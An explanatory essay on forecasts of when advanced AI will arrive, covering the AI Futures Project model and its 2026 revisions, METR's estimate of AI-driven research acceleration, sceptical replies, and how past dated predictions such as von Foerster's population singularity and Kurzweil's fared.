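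On separate Metaculus questions, the median date for a weaker form of general AI is September 2027, and the median wait from then to superintelligence is 28 months. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and only 357 people answered the question about the wait. But superintelligence could come first if forecasters expect superhuman thinking to arrive before robots that can assemble things.

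### How the AI Futures Model works

The most detailed public model of AI dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a research organisation best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The model tracks effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and estimates how much is needed for AI to reach a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather give up all its human researchers than stop using the SAR. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

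*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three "anchors", or ways to place the Automated Coder on this scale. The original anchor was METR's time horizon. A forecaster picks the horizon that an Automated Coder would need and extrapolates the trend to that point, but nobody knows which horizon is long enough. In the model's first version, Daniel Kokotajlo required 3 years at an 80% success rate, while Eli Lifland's figure was about 125 years. They differ by 5.4 doublings, which would take two and a half years at five and a half months per doubling.

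It matters less if the doublings get shorter, which the authors consider likely. They argue that an AI which beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the trend must reach infinity at some date. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a physicist objected that chess programs became superhuman long ago without becoming infinitely strong. He thought a horizon of about ten years would exceed what any engineer achieves in a career. If he is right, the trend can stay exponential, which would make the date later, but the threshold should be much lower, which would make it earlier.

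The authors now prefer to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model follows the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. If U₀ is today's uplift, U₁ the uplift of an Automated Coder and D the doubling time, the wait is

D × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. The excess over 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after a correction for the unusually strong Mythos Preview, the wait falls to 15 months. If present uplift is only 1.04, the low end of METR's second trial of coding tools, the wait is 44 months. METR's trials showed that present uplift is hard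 to measure, and this uncertainty alone can move the date by about two years.

The last anchor is the leading company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasters can guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, convert that revenue to a score, and estimate when AI will reach it. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

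Kokotajlo found it striking that all three anchors gave him nearly the same answer. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results first. Still, he made all the guesses with the same general view of AI, and the authors acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced them.

After the Automated Coder, the model simulates how AI speeds up its own development. It gives particular weight to research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In earlier versions, a better algorithm made the automated researchers more capable as soon as they discovered it. The August version simulates the leading model's training run, so an improvement counts only once a company has trained a model with it. If training takes two months, for example, five successive generations take at least ten months, however quickly AI finds the improvements. This change made very fast takeoffs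 less likely, much as a delay removed the blow-up from Li and colleagues' equations.

The authors then adjust the results by hand. Brendan Halstead thought the model might still leave out steps that have to happen in sequence, so he required, with a 25% probability, at least six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. He also shortened some of the slowest takeoffs because the model doesn't include the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and manufacturing.

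### Revisions from December 2025 to November 2026

The forecasters have changed their dates several times within a year. The model they released in December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than their work for *AI 2027* had. One of them said that this clashed with his intuitions and that he had mostly gone with the model.

| Update | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
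|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. METR had released a new version of its test, new models had continued the fast trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the horizon he required from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

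A simpler calculation shows that his shorter doubling time had twice the effect of his lower requirement. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 1.5 hours and doubles steadily. With his old doubling time of 5.5 months, it takes about 66 months to reach the old requirement of 3 working years. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves 9 months, while shortening the doubling time to 4 months saves 18. Together they cut the wait to about 42 months. The 1.5-month difference in doubling time is well within the range of METR's own estimates.

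The authors introduced new anchors in August, but their dates changed little. They also made all the dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some authors had ignored government intervention, although their documentation implied that they allowed for it.

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. The whole team now expects SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Coding should be easier to automate than research as a whole, so their views have shifted further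 than comparing the dates in the table would suggest.

### The calculations behind 2027

Lifland and colleagues don't rely on one calculation. They extrapolate several measures and compare the results:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement in AI's research taste | July to September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
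| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July to December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The extrapolations of research taste, self-reported uplift and automation leave out further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. But workers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the date based on self-reported uplift too early. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute.

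The earliest date comes from running the model many times with different assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September. This has some support, since Halstead cited preliminary tests in August in which Claude Opus 5 equalled human experts on research questions with checkable answers. But models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests of AI. If the runs must also show a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the date gets later, because progress must then have been growing less steeply than in most of the runs that meet only the November condition.

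Filtering works well if the model is right and an unlikely outcome has occurred. But a result to which the model gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the model. If a forecaster was 90% confident in the model and thinks a rival model would have given the same result a 20% chance, her confidence should fall to 64% by Bayes' rule. The authors looked for a fault in their model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion, so they don't know whether the same fault affects the runs they kept.

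The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. If the total acceleration was only 1.3, which METR considers plausible, and AI caused 80% of it, the AI-driven part would be 1.24. Someone who thought 1.7 very unlikely before seeing such an imprecise measurement should normally settle on a lower figure.

### Other forecasters after METR's assessment

Some people outside the project moved their forecasts just as far. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He bases this partly on METR's findings and partly on how quickly AI has advanced in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026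 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year that is powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down.

Mowshowitz changed his forecast less because he already expected fast progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. In his view, many people are revising their forecasts now because they did not previously believe what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their internal progress. If so, people learned less in November than their many revisions that month suggest.

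The most detailed sceptical reply came from Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely accepted METR's findings. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing for *training*, but not in computing for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that if computing for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would speed up by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

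He also doubts the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October. In the same model, even a sevenfold uplift would mean that the company would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar choice. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. According to Tadepalli, this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up progress by only 10% to 12%.

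Multiplying 1.24 by 1.1 gives 1.36, well below METR's central estimate of 1.9 but close to the 1.4 it found when it included models from all developers. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is higher than OpenAI's survey implies, though not by much. The survey is a limited check on METR's estimates because researchers at another company answered it, and they compared new AI with slightly older AI rather than with no AI.

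Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic even though its reported gains from automating research look smaller than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research now decided who leads, DeepMind should have fallen behind. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic may have better models that it hasn't released.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

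### Why panels and modellers disagree

Some of the gap arises because people are forecasting different events. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that often go together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two, so a forecast of SAR in 2027 doesn't contradict a forecast of AGI in 2050.

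The modellers give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Different definitions don't explain this gap, because TED-AI has to match top experts, while the panel's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional. If TED-AI existed, it should meet the panel's definition as soon as a company sold it cheaply enough and most panellists recognised it as AGI.

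The modellers also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas the panel's question has no such condition. This can explain only part of the gap. If the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, the overall chance would fall to 5% only if there were a 90% chance of a slowdown that prevents it.

Newer evidence doesn't explain most of the gap either. The panel answered about six months before METR's assessment, and some of its members have probably changed their minds since. But in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had access to much the same public evidence as the panel and already expected automated coding in 2028 and 2030, respectively. In response to the assessment, Kokotajlo then moved his median for SAR from the end of 2028 into 2027. A shift of about a year would barely affect a median in the 2050s.

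The biggest remaining disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. The modellers treat TED-AI as one more research problem, which a huge automated workforce would solve quickly. Tadepalli notes that people with later dates usually dispute this step. They expect AI to need data from fields such as medicine or management, which AI research cannot supply. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it provides no evidence on this question. A forecaster could therefore accept all of METR's findings and move her SAR date to 2027, but barely change her TED-AI date.

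METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute had already studied this disagreement in a small pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked what would follow if AI reached certain hypothetical results, so that everyone would reason from the same evidence. The participants still disagreed considerably about what those results would mean. Better measurements of AI's research skills may therefore bring forecasters' dates for SAR closer together, but not their dates for later milestones.

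### What agreement and disagreement can show

Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, forecasting sites and models had all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that this consistency strengthens the signal. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their review, which RAND staff then checked and revised.) The consistency would be much stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but forecasters study the same charts and read one another's work. FutureSearch, a company that compared well-known forecasters' dates, found that nearly all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

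The effect of shared information is easy to calculate. If n forecasts have the same typical error s, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ (rho), the typical error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 100 independent forecasts reduces the error by 90%. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the error by only about 10%, and adding another thousand forecasters hardly helps.

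Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different dates. The data must therefore be consistent with a wide range of dates, and a reader who adopts one expert's narrow range is ignoring that. Time won't settle every dispute quickly. Suppose a reader trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally and takes their estimates of the chance of an explosion before 2029 to be 20% and 50% respectively. If it hasn't happened by then, she should still give Kokotajlo's view 38% weight, against 62% for Erdil's.

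A narrow range from a single model deserves particular caution, because it includes only the uncertainties that the modellers chose to vary. In August, Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80% to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. This roughly doubled the chance of a date after 2034. Evidence that arrived three months later pointed to earlier dates instead, but a forecaster can't know in advance in which direction a model is wrong. The November methods have a similar weakness. Their dates for SAR lie within about a year and a half of one another, but most of them depend on recent data from Anthropic, so a fault in that data could shift those dates together.

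No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so nobody can check these forecasts the way weather forecasters check whether it rains on 70% of the days to which they gave a 70% chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend treating dates as scenarios to prepare for and agreeing beforehand on what would prompt a new assessment. One trigger they suggest is AI that completes software projects of several weeks without help. If the length of tasks that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, models that can now finish week-long tasks would reach four-week tasks in about seven months.

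## How earlier dated predictions turned out

Many older predicted dates have passed, and forecasters have also predicted smaller events, such as test scores, whose outcomes are now known. It is too early to grade forecasts that put human-level AI in 2030 or 2050.

### A population singularity on 13 November 2026

The clearest test so far of a singularity date concerns people instead of machines. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They assumed that growth speeds up as the population rises, because people can communicate, and a larger group can cooperate better against hunger and other dangers. If N is the population and t the year, then

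dN/dt = a × N^(1+1/k)

where a is a constant. The solution is a hyperbola,

N = K / (D − t)^k

which reaches infinity in the year D. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, give the fitted values as K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and D = 2026.87. The equation has the same form as the one Chan and colleagues use for automated AI research. Their exponent ε is 0.39, and the corresponding number here is 1/k, or about 1.01, so each doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate.

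The calculation gave a date of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. According to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster searched that range for a suitable date and found Friday, 13 November 2026, which was also his birthday. He and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These shrinking margins make the date look increasingly certain, but only if the equation is right.

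The table compares the curve with the actual population at the start of each year, in billions.

| Year | Curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For decades, the world's population was larger than the hyperbola predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) adds that conventional demographic forecasts were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, while the hyperbola did better. Anyone comparing the methods' results in 1975 would therefore have preferred the hyperbola, which soon failed.

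Writers disagree about when world population left the curve. Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, dates the departure to 1960, and Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues say it became evident in the late 1970s. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the historian Alan MacEachern, who thinks the curve began to lose accuracy around 1993. Much of the disagreement arises because the growth rate changed long before total population fell below the curve. TechSpot reports that the link between population size and growth rate began to weaken in the mid-1960s. Population was above the curve at the time, so slower growth did not bring it back to the curve until the mid-1990s. Someone tracking the growth rate could in principle have noticed the problem about thirty years before someone tracking only the total. Similarly, a better test of an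 accelerating model of AI progress is whether each doubling takes less time than the last, rather than whether the latest score is close to the curve.

### Which assumption failed

The equation failed because people chose to have fewer children. Hart (2026) reports in *News just in* that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now. The population took 48 years to grow from 2 to 4 billion and another 48 to reach 8 billion. Under the equation, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity, so the doubling that began in 1974 should have taken about 26 years.

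Von Foerster's prediction depended on larger populations always growing faster. That stopped being true, though not because of hunger or lack of space, and nothing in the first two thousand years of data could have shown that it would. The corresponding assumption in models of an intelligence explosion is that the returns ratio r stays above 1. Li and colleagues begin their paper with von Foerster's date and observe that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software.

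The 5.5-year range did not account for this mistake, because it allowed for scatter in the population estimates but was calculated as if the equation were correct. Even with a singularity at the late end of the range, in mid-2032, the equation would put today's population at around 30 billion.

Whether von Foerster made a mistake depends on how one reads him. The paper's subtitle gives the date only on the condition that the population "grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that he meant it partly as a joke and partly as a call to control population growth. According to the paper, stopping growth would require cutting the birth rate to about half. By Hart's figures, annual births have since fallen from 32 per thousand people to 16, but the population is still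 growing because death rates have fallen too. As a conditional forecast, the date was never wrong, because the condition didn't hold, though a condition as broad as "if the trend continues" would excuse almost any failed extrapolation.

The equation is hard to repair afterwards. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that a hyperbola fits well only from 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. To prevent infinite values, he replaces D − t with √((D − t)² + τ²), where τ is 32 years. With this change, the predicted population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. His curve fits the data up to 2023, but TechSpot puts the population in November 2026 at about 8.3 billion, slightly above the predicted peak. Some of the difference may arise because he used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations figures. According to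 Hart, the best current estimates put the peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 to assess how well people predict when AI will arrive, which a single failed prediction can't show. Of these, 95 gave a date for roughly human-level AI, 62 of them from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs.

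To compare the predictions, Armstrong turned each into one "median" date. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the middle estimate when a prediction summarised the views of several experts. If a prediction concerned AI somewhat below or far above human level and gave no other date, he left the date as it was. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

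Predicted dates often differed by fifty years, even among experts, and seven predictions, three of them by experts, were for dates after 2100. If experts knew something about the date that other people didn't, their predictions should have been closer together.

Armstrong and Sotala expected poor results because people get good at judgments mainly when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AI in thirty years may never find out. They also distinguished "grind", which is progress that comes from more work and money, from insight, which requires an idea nobody has had yet. Project managers estimate grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Many of the 95 predictions relied on the assumption that AI would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, which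 treats AI as a matter of grind without showing that no new ideas are needed.

The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Among the experts, 21 of 62 (34%) predicted it in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern, but that comparison is weak because the sample is small and only predictions with early dates could have failed by then. Still, the similarity suggests that experts and non-experts reached their dates in similar ways.

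The prediction that AI is about twenty years away can be right in some years even if people make it out of habit. In 2012, the usual forecast put AI between 2028 and 2037, a range that includes today's Metaculus median. If AI arrives in that range, people who made this forecast in 2012 will have been right, but so will the 2012 forecast of anyone who had repeated the same number every year since 1950.

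### The Maes–Garreau law

Sceptics often suspect that people predict technology that could save them from death will arrive just in time to do so. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In 1993 Maes had looked at colleagues who publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and the dates they gave fell around their own seventieth birthdays.

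Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Twelve (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that range, so the observed share is not much higher than chance. The suspicion may be true of a few of Maes's colleagues, but not of AI forecasters in general.

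The test covers only the strict version of the law, in which AI arrives at the very end of the predictor's life. People may still prefer dates they could live to see, and checking that would require comparing the answers of younger and older forecasters. A selfish motive would not make a date wrong, either. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, but his age does not affect how fast people can build nanobots.

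### Dates that came too early

I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. No one did, but he gave no number, so we can't score his forecast exactly. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If Good meant 55%, his score is 0.30, slightly worse than a 50% forecast, and if he meant 95%, it is 0.90.

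In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. No program is known to have managed this by 2000. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. This met Turing's 30% threshold but persuaded few researchers that the program could think. By the 30% measure, his prediction was about fourteen years too early, and it was off by more than that if the program also has to be intelligent.

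Forecasts of molecular assemblers have been less accurate. In 1995 *Wired* asked five researchers, including Drexler and Smalley, when the first assembler would exist. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025, and Drexler's was 2015. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, founded in 2002, thought molecular manufacturing might arrive between 2010 and 2015, more plausibly by 2020, and almost certainly by 2025. All these dates have passed without an assembler, and laboratories still place carbon atoms two at a time. If "almost certainly" meant 95%, the 2025 forecast has a Brier score of 0.90.

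Forecasting a technology includes predicting how much money it will attract, so these dates were wrong even if, as supporters can argue, nobody paid for the research programme they assumed. Around 2009, Storrs Hall expected no such programme and predicted early laboratory prototypes in 2030 or even 2040, which could still be right. The size of the earlier errors is unknown. Drexler's date of 2015 is at least eleven years too early and could turn out to be fifty years too early.

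Vinge's range from 1993 ends in 2030, about four years from now. He has a good chance of being right if AI automates its own research in 2027, as some modellers expect, but a poor one if the expert panel's median of 2050 is more accurate.

### Kurzweil's scorecard

Kurzweil has made more checkable predictions than almost any other writer on the singularity. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He reported a success rate of 86%, counting the first two groups as successes.

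Volunteers who rated Kurzweil's predictions for Stuart Armstrong were less generous. They judged fewer than half of the predictions for 2009 to be true or mostly true, and later rated more than half of those for 2019 simply false. Both sets came from the same book, so Kurzweil's accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, much as Farmer and Lafond found for forecasts of technology costs.

The wording of the predictions explains much of the difference between the scores. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer, which is easy to check and was wrong. He also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate between languages. Translation programs for phones existed in 2009, so a generous grader could mark this as correct, while a strict one would ask how many people held conversations through them.

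The percentage of predictions that came true also doesn't show how hard they were to make. Predicting in 1999 that computers would be smaller and cheaper in ten years took little insight, since they had been getting smaller and cheaper for decades. Many of the 147 predictions depended on that trend and were likely to succeed or fail together, so they amount to far fewer than 147 separate tests. None of them tested the step from human-level AI to a merger of brains and computers. Even if Kurzweil's own figure of 86% were right, it wouldn't mean that his 2045 date has an 86% chance of being right.

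### Dates that came too late

More recently, forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests. The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. They expected 57% on a test of general knowledge, and the actual score was 67.5%. Their forecasts were slightly too low for video recognition and slightly too high for resistance to deliberately misleading images. The large errors were therefore limited to language models, where a new method had started to work.

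The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores by solving five of the six problems. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. Both groups also underestimated progress on other tests of AI.

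Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases, so one surprise is only weak evidence of poor calibration. Several surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, although they may share a cause. If a forecaster underestimates how much language models will improve, every forecast about language models will be too low, and five failed forecasts may result from only one mistake.

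Surveys about 2025 don't consistently underestimate progress as the 2021 and 2022 forecasts did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports a survey in which people expected AI to score 88% by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The actual score was 81%. But the same people predicted only about half of the revenue that leading AI companies earned.

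### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with many checkable figures. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, compared the figures for 2025 with what happened, and for each one calculated the pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, a preliminary estimate was about 75%. They judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule, including one of AI assistants that could order a meal but rarely found regular users.

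The average covers large differences:

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached this by October |

On the software test, AI made less than a fifth of the expected gain, while revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

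The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they grouped similar predictions together. When they counted each prediction separately, a method they consider a worse guide, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The choice of average therefore changes the result by more than the five months of new data did. The time horizon result similarly depends on whether METR's measurements are compared with the 2025 model or with the published graph. The measurements were rising 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model, which puts the forecast about on schedule. Because the graph contained an error, they were rising only 0.66 times as fast as its line, which makes the graph's forecast about 50% too fast.

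Grades like these can be used to revise a date. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything after April 2025 happens at 65% of the scenario's pace, this takes place between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it takes place between August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February the authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in the following years, and their model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 after correcting for this.

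A constant pace was a doubtful assumption, however, since the scenario's most important claim is that AI speeds up its own development. In February the forecasters thought this effect was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, it appeared to be about five months ahead of the scenario. The forecast was thus too fast on most of the measures graded for 2025 but too slow on the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Part of this reversal may come from better measurement instead of faster progress, since estimates of how much AI helps researchers remain uncertain.

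Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, as Kurzweil did, but they published a spreadsheet with every numerical prediction and its outcome, so readers who distrust the 65% can calculate their own figure. They also recorded errors in their graph and earlier estimates, though omitting these could have made their work look more accurate.

### Why early errors show up first

If an event hasn't happened yet, every forecast of it that has already failed was too early. Suppose that in 2000, ten people predicted the same invention, one for 2010, one for 2020, and so on up to 2100, and the invention actually arrives in 2055. Five of the predictions were too early and five were too late. But by 2026 only the predictions for 2010 and 2020 have failed, so an observer might conclude that people always expect the invention too soon.

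The failed dates for human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's collection and the failed dates for assemblers both have this bias. They show that some people were far too confident, but not that today's forecasts are too early on average. Benchmark contests are a fairer test because the organisers set a date in advance and check the score then, so errors in either direction show up at the same time.

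AI has many such milestones, and forecasters have predicted some too early and others too late. Shifting every AI forecast by a fixed number of years, in either direction, would therefore have made some of them worse, so it is better to widen the range on both sides. Nanotechnology has few intermediate milestones that anyone forecast with numbers, and its dated predictions that have failed so far were all too early. The bias just described explains part of that pattern. But forecasters who said "almost certainly by 2025" left little room for a later date, so their failure is good evidence that they, at least, misjudged either the difficulty or the funding. It is also a reason to give later dates more weight when the same arguments come up again.

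Some predictions can't be graded until people agree on what was predicted. The Mathematical Olympiad has set problems, official graders and a published score for each medal, so people had little room to dispute whether AI had reached the gold-medal standard. The singularity has no comparable test, so Altman could declare in July that it had already arrived.
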